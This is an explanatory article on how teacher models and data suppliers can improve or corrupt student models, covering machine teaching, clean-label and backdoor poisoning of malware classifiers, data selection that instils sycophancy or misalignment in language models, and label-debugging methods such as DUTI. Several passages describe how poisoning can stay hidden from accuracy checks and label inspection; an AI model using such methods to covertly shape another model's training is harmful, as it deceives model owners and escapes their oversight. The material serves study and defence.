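# Telling a teacher model's helpful influence on a student model from its corrupting influence

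## What does it mean for a teacher model to help or to corrupt a student?

In machine learning, a teacher is a model, person or program that supplies or chooses the data on which another model, the student, trains. A company may train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one, or buy labels for its training data from an outside service. In both cases, the student's behaviour depends on what the teacher supplied, so the teacher can correct the student's errors or introduce new ones.

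A student's owner is the person or organization that trains it and whose purposes it should serve. Owners can rarely check everything a teacher gives them. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a security firm gets data to train a student that sorts computer programs into malicious and benign. Anyone, including an attacker, can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, which runs existing antivirus engines on each file and attaches their verdicts as labels. The firm then acquires the labelled files, and may add a small set that its own staff have vetted. It needs tens to hundreds of millions of files, and screening them takes specialists and special tools. This student therefore has two outside teachers, the engines that supply its labels and the people who submit its examples.

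### How a teacher gets into the training

Each item of training data in the malware case is a pair, an input *x* (the file, or a list of its features) and a label *y* (malicious or benign). The student is a function *f* with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ, and its output for a given file is its prediction. A loss function *l* measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Training looks for the parameters that make the total loss over the data set *D* as small as possible, which Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, write as

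L(D, θ) = Σ l(f_θ(x_i), y_i).

A common choice for *l* is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the supplied label. If the label is "malicious", a student that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3.

The sum does not depend on who supplied a label or whether the label is true. If the engines have marked a piece of malware as benign, a student that recognises it as malware incurs the heavy loss, and training pushes the student away from the right answer. Standard learning algorithms also treat their data as independent draws from the world, even when a teacher has built the data set on purpose, as Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. Machine teaching is the study of how to find training data that bring a given learning algorithm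 to a chosen target. Mathematically, it is a bilevel problem, an optimisation over data with the student's own training nested inside it.

Developers first pre-train a language model on enormous amounts of varied material, which produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train the model further on a specific data set. Developers often use a teacher model's outputs as that data set.

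A teacher can influence a student in several ways. Most simply, it can label examples that came from elsewhere. It can instead leave the labels unchanged and choose which examples the student sees, or alter some of them. A language model can also write the training text itself, including questions and worked answers. Another option is to provide soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible answers. If the student is learning to classify files, a hard label of "malicious" trains it towards certainty, whereas a soft label of 0.7 trains it towards a probability of 0.7 and so conveys that the file is a doubtful case. Training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs, whether text or probabilities, is called distillation. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of models or to move an ability from one model to another, as Cloud, Le and colleagues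 (2026) explain in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

### Improvement and tampering

Wu and colleagues divide a teacher's impact on a student into two types, according to the teacher's goal. In prediction improvement, the teacher tries to correct the student's wrong predictions, as when a technology company brings in a domain expert to fix a poor model. In prediction tampering, the teacher stealthily makes the student misclassify particular inputs for the teacher's own benefit. The researchers used the same algorithm for both purposes in their experiments, and tested each on data sets that included malware.

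Wu and colleagues use two categories, but Zhu and colleagues place each application on a scale from "angelic" to "adversarial" according to its intention. Personalised education and the debugging of machine learners are at the angelic end. Data poisoning, which means changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a chosen way, is at the adversarial end. One of their examples is a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold to the mail it receives. An attacker who knows the algorithm sends it emails designed to move the threshold so that certain spam gets through. Zhu and colleagues describe the attacker as the teacher and the filter as an unsuspecting student.

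Both schemes classify teachers by their goals, which may be the goals of the people running the teacher if it is a program. This works for designing an algorithm, since the designer has to know the goal. But an owner sees files, labels and a trained student, and has to guess the goal. The schemes also have no category for a teacher that tries to improve the student but makes it worse. The broader term "corrupting influence" includes that case, because it means any influence that makes the student worse by the owner's standard, whether or not anyone intended it. Tampering is deliberate corrupting influence, where the student ends up giving predictions that the teacher wants and the owner would reject.

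### Intent, truth and effect

The teacher's intent, the truth of each item it supplied, and the effect on the student are separate questions. An owner can at least check whether an item is true or false, but can't infer from the result whether the teacher meant well or whether the student ended up better.

A false training example can help a student learn. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who may use only correct labels, from a lying teacher, who may pair any label with any input, and they give a case in which only the lying teacher can teach the right answer. The student has to learn the line *y* = θ*x*, where the correct slope is 1. It uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty of weight λ on large slopes, so from a single example it learns the slope *xy*/(*x*² + λ). If λ = 1 and the example has *x* = 1, the true label, 1, gives a slope of one half, while the false label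 2 gives a slope of exactly 1. How far the label must depart from the truth depends on the student. The same false label gives a slope of two thirds when λ = 2 and a slope of 2 when there is no penalty, so a teacher who misjudges its student can do damage with a label that would have been perfect for another.

True items can also do harm. In the malware case, a saboteur may be able to supply only true items, because antivirus engines assign the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives malware classification as an example of a setting where the attacker doesn't control the labels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In this method, called clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples and leaves the labels correct. *SAGE* (2026) notes that an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label misses these examples, because each is consistent with its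 label.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, offer newer evidence from language models. They trained two versions of one model, one to accept a risk of harm to people when its task called for it and the other to avoid such harm. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and only the correct answers were used to train students. The students improved on held-out exam questions whichever version had taught them. But on a separate test, in which a model must choose between its assigned objective and somebody's safety, one student avoided the harmful action 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. Its exam scores were 56% and 58%, respectively. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and nearly absent in one student, so it should not be treated as a general law of distillation. It does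 show that training a student only on correct answers doesn't guarantee that the teacher's influence is harmless.

Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, because a "malicious" label on a clean file looks the same whether a saboteur or a campaigner for better testing put it there. A dispute in the antivirus industry shows the problem. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, recounts a test that the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and reported to VirusTotal, a service that pools verdicts from many antivirus engines, that Kaspersky's product detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous. Anonymous former employees later told Reuters that Kaspersky had gone on to sabotage its rivals by getting their products to flag good files. Kaspersky Lab (2015)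 called the accusation false. It said that it had wanted the 2010 test, which it describes as involving 20 files, to expose the practice of blocking files merely because another vendor had, and that the files were useless as well as harmless. It added that in 2012 an unknown party had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing false alarms at several firms, including Kaspersky, and that it was still unclear who was responsible.

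False labels can also spread without anybody lying. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a competitor of Kaspersky's, told KrebsOnSecurity that his firm had once sent testing laboratories slightly modified clean files and told them the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files anyway. A week later half of the antivirus products did, though Dr.Web's own product had never flagged them. More recently, the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives complained in its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) that vendors defend a false alarm by pointing out that other vendors flag the file too, which it called "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe".

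Four common cases can be laid out by their answers to the three questions.

| Case | Did the teacher mean well? | Are the items true? | What happens to the student? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful correction | Yes | Usually | Better | An analyst supplies the right verdicts for files that the student had misjudged |
| Honest mistake | Yes | Some are false | Worse on some inputs | An engine flags a clean program and the student copies the verdict |
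| Deliberate tampering | No | Either | Worse where the teacher chose | A malware author submits files that teach the student to pass the author's own programs |
| Trait passed on without intent | No aim either way | Can all be true | Learns the lesson and the trait | Correct maths reasoning from a misaligned language model makes its student misaligned, as Cloud and colleagues found |

A trait is a general disposition of a model, such as a preference or a tendency to misbehave. "Misaligned" in the last row means prone to harmful or antisocial answers. The first two rows often describe the same teacher. For example, *MuDD* (2026), a study of lie detection, distilled a teacher that used physiological signals into students that had only video or only sound. In both kinds of student, more predictions changed from wrong to right after distillation than from right to wrong. But in some of the cases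 that became wrong, the student had switched to the teacher's own wrong answer.

### Better by whose standard?

Every entry in the table's fourth column depends on someone's idea of what counts as better. In the formal theory of machine teaching, that someone is the teacher, who tries to minimise what Zhu and colleagues call the teaching risk, a measure of how unsatisfied the teacher is with the student. A malware author whose programs now pass the screen has lowered the teaching risk and so has taught successfully. The mathematics is sound, but it covers how to reach a target, not whether the target is a good one. Judging whether the teaching helped or harmed the student also requires knowing the owner's purposes, which the theory doesn't include.

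Those purposes can seldom be measured by a single number. A malware screen can err by letting malware through or by blocking a clean program, and a teacher can reduce the first kind of error simply by labelling more programs malicious. AV-Comparatives counted between 3 and 85 false alarms when it ran different products over the same clean files, and it warns that a product that catches more malware is not necessarily better if it also raises more false alarms. What counts as an error also depends on who is judging. AV-Comparatives does not count blocking a key generator or a tool for cracking software licences as a false alarm. A firm protecting office computers would probably agree, but the owner of a student meant to find only programs that damage a machine might consider that a mistake.

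The two teachers in Tang and Yen's experiment raise the same difficulty. Either would satisfy an owner who wanted only exam performance. An owner about to put the student in charge of real operations has good reason to reject the teacher that learned to accept harm to people. But the cautious teacher also made its students less willing than untrained ones to continue the task when only property was at stake, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the student is for.

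### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose the owner has settled on a standard and tests the student on 100,000 files (the figures here are invented). Before the teacher's contribution, the student gets 1,000 wrong, an accuracy of 99%. Afterwards, it gets 300 of those right but misjudges 40 files it used to judge correctly, so accuracy rises to 99.26%. The owner should be pleased if the 40 new errors are scattered oddities. But if they all belong to one family of malware, and the author of that family submitted the training files, the student has become useless against the one person who was trying to get past it. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it weights each kind of file by its share of the test set, whereas an attacker can send the misjudged kind as often as they like.

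Poisoning that degrades a model on all its inputs, which NIST calls an availability attack, usually shows up in standard performance figures because the drop in performance is large. NIST separates these attacks from targeted and backdoor attacks, which affect a small set of inputs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

An older experiment with images shows how little a targeted attack may disturb those figures. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained the last layer of an image classifier to tell dogs from fish, adding one altered but correctly labelled picture to 1,800 ordinary ones. They did this 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and the retrained classifier got the target wrong every time. Overall accuracy, initially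 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 0.4, so an owner watching the average would have noticed almost nothing in any run. These conditions favoured the attacker. When the experimenters retrained every layer of a network, they needed about 50 altered pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) studies an attacker who wants a malware classifier to pass only the attacker's own family of malware and still catch everyone else's, which makes the tampering less conspicuous. Severi and colleagues describe the attacker's ideal result as a classifier that gives the same answer as an untampered one on every clean input, and the attacker's answer on every input that carries the trigger. The two classifiers would then get the same score on any test that used only clean files, however large the test.

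## How does a teacher choose data that move a student to a target?

A teacher who wants a particular student has to look for a data set that will produce it. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) described this task as the inverse of machine learning, which starts with a data set and produces a student.

A teacher who already knows the answer may still need training data, because data are often the only thing the teacher can change. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones but can't put that knowledge directly into a student's head, so the geologist picks rock samples to show the student. Similarly, someone who submits files to a threat-intelligence platform can't directly change the parameters of the malware classifier that will train on those files.

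### The bilevel problem

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem in two lines:

minimise over D and θ̂: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D)

subject to: θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

*D* is the data set the teacher supplies, and θ̂ ("theta-hat") is the student's resulting parameters. TeachingRisk measures how far the student is from the teacher's target. If the target is a particular set of parameters, θ*, the risk can be the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*. If only behaviour matters, it can be the student's error rate on a test the teacher chooses. TeachingCost is a penalty on the data, in the simplest case the number of examples. The weight η sets how much TeachingCost counts relative to TeachingRisk, so a large η favours using fewer examples even if the student ends up further from the target.

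The second line is the constraint. The teacher can't choose θ̂ directly, only the data *D* from which the student's algorithm, MachineLearning, computes it. That algorithm usually minimises a loss of its own, which makes the problem bilevel. A teacher can also look for the lowest-cost data that bring the risk below some limit ε, or for the data that give the lowest risk within a budget *B*.

The same two lines describe both repairing wrong labels and poisoning good ones. A poisoner uses a harmful target in the risk and usually measures the cost by how much the existing data change, because large changes attract attention.

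The problem is hard to solve exactly. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten examples out of a thousand, and a teacher would in principle have to train the student on each set to compare them. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple cases are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. Teachers therefore rely on approximations, or on students simple enough that a formula gives the solution.

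### Two examples instead of a thousand

Zhu and colleagues use a simple student to show how much a teacher's knowledge helps. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative below a threshold θ* and positive at or above it. The student doesn't know θ* and may choose any threshold that fits its examples. How many examples does it need to get within 0.001 of θ*?

A passive learner receives random examples. The threshold could lie anywhere between the highest negative and the lowest positive example. With *n* examples that gap is about 1/*n*, so the learner needs about 1,000 to narrow it to 0.001. An active learner chooses inputs and asks for their labels. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval halves the uncertainty each time, so about 10 questions are enough. A teacher who knows θ* needs only 2 examples, one on each side of the threshold and no more than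 0.001 apart. If the student must be more precise, the teacher still needs only 2 examples but has to place them closer together.

The teaching dimension measures how few examples can teach a target. The idea goes back to Goldman and Kearns's *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992; journal version 1995). Given a class of possible rules, a teaching sequence for one rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that is hardest to teach. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. To teach a threshold of 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive. No threshold needs more than two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2.

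Goldman and Kearns required the examples to work for every student that picks a rule consistent with them. The teacher then doesn't need to know the student's algorithm, and the two can't succeed by agreeing on a secret code beforehand. But this requirement makes some simple classes very hard to teach. Suppose a class contains one rule that labels every input positive and, for each input, another rule that labels only that input negative. To teach the all-positive rule, the teacher has to show every input, because any input left out might be the exception. An owner who wants a malware screen with no blind spots faces the same difficulty, unless they can safely assume that similar files should get similar verdicts.

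Most modern students use an algorithm that picks one rule, rather than keeping every rule consistent with the examples. If thresholds can be any real number, no finite set of examples rules out all but one, so the teaching dimension in the original sense is infinite. But Liu and Zhu showed that two examples teach the threshold exactly to a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary midway between the nearest examples of each kind. They also proved that ridge regression without an offset needs one example for any nonzero target, however many parameters it has.

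### The ridge example in full

The ridge-regression student of the first section learns the slope θ of a line *y* = θ*x*. Given one example (*x*, *y*), it chooses the θ that minimises

½(θx − y)² + ½λθ².

The first term is the penalty for missing the example and the second is the penalty for a steep slope. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so *x*(θ*x* − *y*) + λθ = 0, and the student learns θ = *xy*/(*x*² + λ). The teacher rearranges this formula. To produce the slope θ*, it picks any *x* other than zero and supplies the label

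y = θ*(x² + λ)/x.

With a true slope of 1, λ = 1 and *x* = 1, the formula gives a label of 2, the helpful false label from the first section. To teach the false slope −1, the teacher supplies −2. Whether correcting or corrupting this student, the teacher needs only one example and uses the same formula with a different target.

The table gives the slope that three different students learn from a single example at *x* = 1.

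| Label supplied | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true label) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 | −2 | −1 | −2/3 |

An owner who finds the label 2 can't tell which slope the teacher was aiming for. The label gives a slope of exactly 2 if the student is unpenalised and exactly 1 if λ = 1, and the owner doesn't know which the teacher assumed. So a false label doesn't prove bad intent. A teacher who wrongly assumes λ = 1 still does some good if λ is really 2, because the false label brings the student closer to the true slope than the true label would. If there is no penalty, the same mistake does real damage.

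The label −2 is easier to judge. The learned slope always has the same sign as *xy*, so no penalty could make this label useful to a student whose correct slope is positive. The owner can reject the label without guessing what the teacher believed about λ, but still won't know whether it was sabotage or a mistake.

The size of a label's error is less informative than it looks. At *x* = 10, where the true label is 10, the helpful teacher needs only a label of 10.1, whereas the label that teaches −1 is −10.1. With a single example and λ = 1, a label that teaches −1 must be wrong by at least 2.83, whatever the value of *x*. But with 100 copies of an example near *x* = 0.07, each label needs to be wrong by only about 0.28. Limiting the error in each label therefore restrains a saboteur less if they control more of the data.

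### Misleading with true examples

The honest teacher in the first section may use only correct labels, but Zhu and colleagues count a label as correct if it matches the target model, which the teacher chooses. A teacher who wants the slope −1 and labels *x* = 1 with −1 is therefore honest in their sense, even though the label is false. An owner cares whether the labels are true of the world, so from here on "honest" means using only labels that are.

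An honest teacher, which uses only true labels, can still teach a student badly through its choice of examples. If the true slope is 1 and λ = 1, a student trained on a single honest example learns a slope of *x*²/(*x*² + 1). That slope is 0.99 at *x* = 10, close to the truth, but about 0.01 at *x* = 0.1, which is an almost flat line. The honest teacher can't make the student learn a negative slope.

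Something similar happens with thresholds. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and the student puts its boundary midway between the nearest negative and positive examples. If a teacher shows it that 0 is negative and 0.6 is positive, both labels are true, but the student puts its boundary at 0.3 and mislabels everything between 0.3 and 0.5. With true labels, the teacher can shift the boundary no further than 0.25 or 0.75. This shift is possible only because the two examples fit many thresholds and the student's algorithm picks one of them. If the true examples had fitted only one rule, as Goldman and Kearns required, and the true rule was among those considered, the student would have had to learn it.

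Selection can help just as much. In *Machine Teaching and its Applications* (Zhu, 2018), a support vector machine learns a threshold from *n* random examples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If a teacher who knows the threshold keeps only the pair of examples most symmetrical around it, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*². The student does better with only two of the true examples because the teacher has roughly *n*²/4 pairs to choose from, and one of them is likely to be almost perfectly centred on the threshold. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of gain for ridge regression with noisy labels. However, a teacher could as easily search the same pairs for one centred on a wrong threshold, such as 0.4.

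Zhu's 2018 lecture also describes a "camouflage attack", in which the selected examples appear to belong to a different task. In one example, an inspector sees internet discussion group posts about baseball and hockey, all correctly labelled, but the attacker has chosen them so that a classifier trained on them will separate Christian posts from atheist ones. The attacker solves the bilevel problem with the added condition that the chosen posts must not differ too much, by a statistical measure, from the pool they came from.

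Selection also works on language models. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for choosing from existing data, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied it to 740,000 preference pairs, each containing two answers to a prompt, with one marked as better. A small teacher model scored every pair by how much an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree with the user, increased its preference for the answer already marked as better. The experimenters trained students on 25,000 high-scoring pairs. The students became more sycophantic than before, and more sycophantic than students trained on a random selection. A similar selection increased misalignment. Nobody had written or altered any of the answers for this purpose, so an owner checking for tampering would have found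 none.

### What the teacher has to know about the student

The exact constructions above assume a teacher who knows how the student learns. Zhu and colleagues call such a student a clearbox. With a graybox student, the teacher knows only part of the algorithm, for instance that it is ridge regression but not the value of λ, so no finite data set is sure to teach the exact slope. But the teacher can find λ by questioning the student. Suppose it supplies (1, 2), asks for a prediction at *x* = 1 and gets 2/3. Since 2/(1 + λ) = 2/3, λ must be 2, and a second copy of the same example brings the slope to (2 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 2) = 1. If the student's answers are noisy, the teacher needs more questions. With a blackbox student, the teacher can only supply data and see how good the result is.

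The harm done by a teacher's wrong assumption about a student depends on what the assumption is about. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a student that gives every possible rule a score and lowers the score of any rule that an example contradicts. The initial scores represent what the student believed beforehand, and the learning rate determines how much each contradiction lowers a score. If the teacher's estimates of the initial scores are off by at most 20%, the student's final error is at most 1.5 times the intended limit. But a wrong estimate of the learning rate can leave the student with an error of one half or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

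The reason is that the teacher stops too early. A teacher that assumes the rate is 1 predicts that a single contradiction will eliminate a wrong rule, but if the actual rate is 0.1, the rule keeps 90% of its score. The student may learn almost nothing, even though all the labels in this model are true and the teacher is meant to help. Devidze and colleagues suggest measuring the student's actual progress instead of relying on the teacher's prediction. An owner could use the same check on a teacher whose purpose is unknown.

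Experiments with people also show that the teacher needs a good model of the student. Zhu's 2018 lecture reports one in which people trained on an optimised set of examples scored 72.5% on a categorisation test, against 69.8% for people trained on random examples. In another, people scored 69.3% with the optimised set, 67.2% with random examples and 71.2% with a set chosen to cover the categories. The optimised set was the best one for the cognitive model of the student, so the experimenters revised that model.

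Knowing how the student is trained can matter a great deal for language models too. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a generator model to write data that would push a student model towards a chosen goal. The generator rewrites Wikipedia articles, and a copy of the student trains on them. The program calculates how the student's final score would have changed if each rewritten article had counted slightly more. This is a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's final performance with respect to its training data or settings. The generator gets a higher reward for articles that would have raised the score, the student is reset, and the cycle repeats.

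To test how precise this control could be, the researchers chose a target that no ordinary training would have, a QR code in a 21-by-21 patch of the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Ordinary training on the rewritten articles produced the code. In a simpler test, with the number 67 as the pattern, the generator produced the pattern perfectly only when its calculations covered all 96 steps of the student's training and used the right optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. When the calculations assumed a simpler optimiser, the articles did not produce the pattern, even if the student later trained with the right one.

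Instilling a broad trait doesn't require such precision. The preference pairs selected for sycophancy also affected students of a different kind from the model that scored the pairs. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking data sets with unwanted effects by testing candidates on one small model. Many of the effects carried over to models of other sizes and families. Keeping the details of training secret may therefore prevent a very exact manipulation, but an owner shouldn't count on it to prevent a cruder one.

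### When the student knows that it is being taught

Zhu and colleagues consider some students that, unlike standard learning algorithms, take the teacher into account. In their example, a student with λ = 2 receives (1, 2) and knows the teacher assumed λ = 1. The student first calculates the slope that a student with λ = 1 would learn, 2/(1 + 1) = 1. It then replaces (1, 2) with (1, 3), from which it learns the slope the teacher intended, 3/(1 + 2) = 1.

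This removes the damage from an honest misjudgement, but it recovers the teacher's target whatever that target is. A student that trusts its teacher therefore becomes easier to corrupt as it understands the teacher better. Given (1, −2), the same student infers that the teacher's target is −1, translates the example to (−1, 3) and learns exactly −1. Without the translation it would have learned −2/3.

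A student can also use its knowledge of good teaching to judge its teacher. In the threshold example, it knows that a competent teacher would give one example just below the threshold and one just above, even though it doesn't know where the threshold is. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the student could explain this to a human teacher. The student could also become wary of a teacher who offers 0 and 0.6, since a helpful teacher who knew the threshold would have no reason to leave such a gap. But a helpful teacher who didn't know the threshold might leave one, so the gap is a reason to ask for more examples, not proof of deceit.

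Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, give a formula for this kind of wariness in people:

P(h | x) ∝ Σₛ P(x | h, s) P(h) P(s).

Here *h* is a possible truth, *x* is the hint and *s* is a strategy the sender might be following, such as helping or concealing. The receiver estimates how likely a sender following each strategy would be to give this hint if *h* were true, and weights that likelihood by how plausible *h* and the strategy were beforehand. A receiver who is sure the sender is helping takes a suggestive hint at face value, while one who suspects concealment gives it less weight or counts it against the conclusion it suggests.

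In a game that tested the senders' side, players took the role of a pirate who must give an explorer a true hint about which of four treasure maps is genuine. A misleading hint marked places where treasure really lay, but in a pattern resembling one of the false maps. Players chose misleading hints far more often when told that the explorer expected a hint from a teammate than when told that the explorer expected one from an opponent. With the suspicious explorer, they turned to hints that pointed to no particular map. In an earlier version, changing only the number of deceivers in the pirate's crew had made no detectable difference, so the suspicion had to be obvious before it changed what the senders did.

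## How can a teacher find and repair errors in a student's training data?

Someone repairing a data set usually doesn't know the target, unlike the teachers in the previous section, who looked for data that would produce a known one. They suspect that some labels are wrong but don't know which, and they can't say in advance what a student trained on the right labels would look like. But they can often check a few answers carefully. A bank could ask its best officers to reconsider forty loan applications, and a security firm could have its analysts examine a few dozen files in detail. The checked examples become trusted items, meaning that the data set's owner has verified their correct answers independently of whoever supplied the training data.

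A few dozen trusted items are seldom enough to train a good student, but a teacher can use them to search for errors in the rest of the data. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents an algorithm for this, DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), aimed especially at systematic errors. These are harder to spot than a single wrong label, which stands out among many similar items. If a prejudiced official has turned down every applicant of a certain kind, for example, the wrong labels all agree with one another, so none of them looks odd.

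### The smallest change that fits the trusted items

DUTI needs the training set, the trusted items and the student's learning algorithm. The owner can also state how confident they are in each trusted item. The search is a bilevel problem like the one in the previous section, with the trusted items in place of the unknown target. DUTI looks for new labels, as close as possible to the old ones, such that a student retrained on them predicts the trusted items correctly and agrees with the new labels. It flags the training items whose labels had to change as possible errors.

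A small invented example shows why the second condition matters. A student without a penalty learns the slope of a line *y* = θ*x*, and the true slope is 1. Its training items are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 2), so the second label is wrong. The slope it learns is the sum of the products *xy* divided by the sum of the squares *x*², which is 4/6, or two thirds. The owner has one trusted item, (3, 3), for which the student predicts 2.

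The smallest change that makes the student predict 3 is raising the third item's label from 2 to 3, but this corrupts a good label and leaves the bad one unchanged. The student would then have a slope of 1 but disagree with two of its three training labels. Changing the second label from −1 to 1 is a bigger change, but it satisfies both conditions because every item then lies on the line.

### From a search to a calculation

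Trying every possible set of new labels would take far too long, so Zhang and colleagues turn both conditions into penalties. If δᵢ is the change to the label of training item *i*, DUTI chooses the changes that minimise

(1/m) Σ cⱼ l(f_θ(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ l(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ + δᵢ) + (γ/n) Σ |δᵢ|.

The first term is the student's loss on the *m* trusted items, marked with a tilde, where *c* is the owner's confidence in each. The second is its loss on the *n* training items with their new labels. The third penalizes the total change to the labels, weighted by γ. Penalizing the absolute size of each change, rather than its square, tends to leave most labels exactly as they were.

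The parameters θ must still be those the student would learn from the changed labels. Zhang and colleagues restrict DUTI to students whose training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. At that point the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so an equation setting the slope to zero (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker condition) can replace the inner problem of training. DUTI also uses this equation to calculate how far each parameter would move if one label changed slightly. From these rates of change, it works out which labels to adjust and in which direction.

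In classification, a label such as "malicious" can't change by a small amount, so DUTI uses soft labels, which give each class a probability. It measures the change to a label by how much probability has moved away from the original class, and flags the item as suspect when another class becomes the most probable.

When γ is very large, the penalty for changing any label outweighs the benefit. DUTI starts at the value where the first change becomes worthwhile, then repeatedly halves γ and solves the problem again. It ranks the labels that change earliest as the most suspect and breaks ties by putting larger changes first. It stops once it has flagged more labels than the expert has agreed to examine. In the example with three labels, only the wrong one ever changes. The suggested replacement for its value of −1 is 0 after the first halving, then 0.5, then 0.75, and so on towards 1.

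The suggestions then go to a human expert, who decides whether each suspect really is an error.

### Influence functions

A cheaper way to look for suspects is to ask what a tiny change to each training example would do, without following the change any further. An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a small change to one training example changes a prediction. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example *z* on a test example *z′* as

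I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The last factor, the gradient of the loss on *z*, is the direction in which that example pulls the student's parameters. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement of the parameters, which move further where the loss is flat. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on *z′*. In this version, a positive score means *z* helps, because the loss on *z′* would rise if *z* counted for slightly less.

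Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to labels by calculating how a small change in each training label would affect the loss on the trusted items. This is the gradient of the first term of DUTI's objective when every trusted item is given equal confidence. An influence function is therefore a first-order approximation to a simplified DUTI. It uses the gradient only once, at the existing labels, and leaves out the requirement that the student agree with its own data.

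In the three-label example, the omission is enough to point the expert to the wrong item.

| Training item | Correct label | Influence of the label on the trusted loss | Gradient of DUTI's first two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −0.78 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −2.11 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | −2 | −1.56 |

All the numbers are negative because raising any label would bring the slope closer to 1. The influence function ranks the third item first, although its label is correct, because items with a larger *x* have more leverage over the slope. It doesn't distinguish the wrong label from the correct one at the same *x*. DUTI's gradient is largest for the wrong label, which is furthest from the student's prediction.

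### Tests with known errors

Zhang and colleagues knew of no public data set that identified its wrong labels and gave the correct ones, so they built four.

| Data | Training items | Trusted items | Errors | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 340 | 40 | 96 | The label disagrees with a classifier trained on older applicants |
| Adult income | 1,000 | 40 | 218 | The label disagrees with a classifier trained on men |
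| Blurred digits | 400 | 160 | 133 | The label is not the digit in the picture |
| Sine curve | 100 | 3 | 24 | The point lies on a peak that the experimenters turned upside down |

Earlier research had suggested that the German loan data were biased against applicants under 25. The experimenters trained a classifier on 620 older applicants and treated its decisions as correct for everyone. They made the trusted items by applying it to 20 younger and 20 older applicants, and hid everyone's age from the student. DUTI found the 96 errors with fewer false alarms than an influence function, a rule that copies the label of the nearest trusted item, or a method that looks for labels inconsistent with their neighbours. The last method did worse even though it was given the number of errors of each kind. DUTI also performed best on the income data, which the experimenters prepared in the same way.

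These two tests measure how well DUTI recovers a chosen standard, which is not quite the same as how well it finds false labels. The income label records whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. A woman's label can record her earnings accurately and still count as one of the 218 errors, because the classifier trained on men predicted that somebody with her job and education would earn more. An owner who wants to predict fair pay might welcome changing her label, but for an owner who wants to predict actual pay, the change would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

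The digits are a simpler test. The experimenters blurred 400 digit images, had a neural network label the blurred versions, and attached those labels to the sharp originals, to imitate a person with poor eyesight labeling them. DUTI and the influence function were almost equally good at detecting the 133 wrong labels. DUTI was better at finding the correct label, and correctly repaired more than half of them within 200 attempts. The expert still has plenty of work to do. For example, DUTI suggested 7 for a 4 that had been labeled 8.

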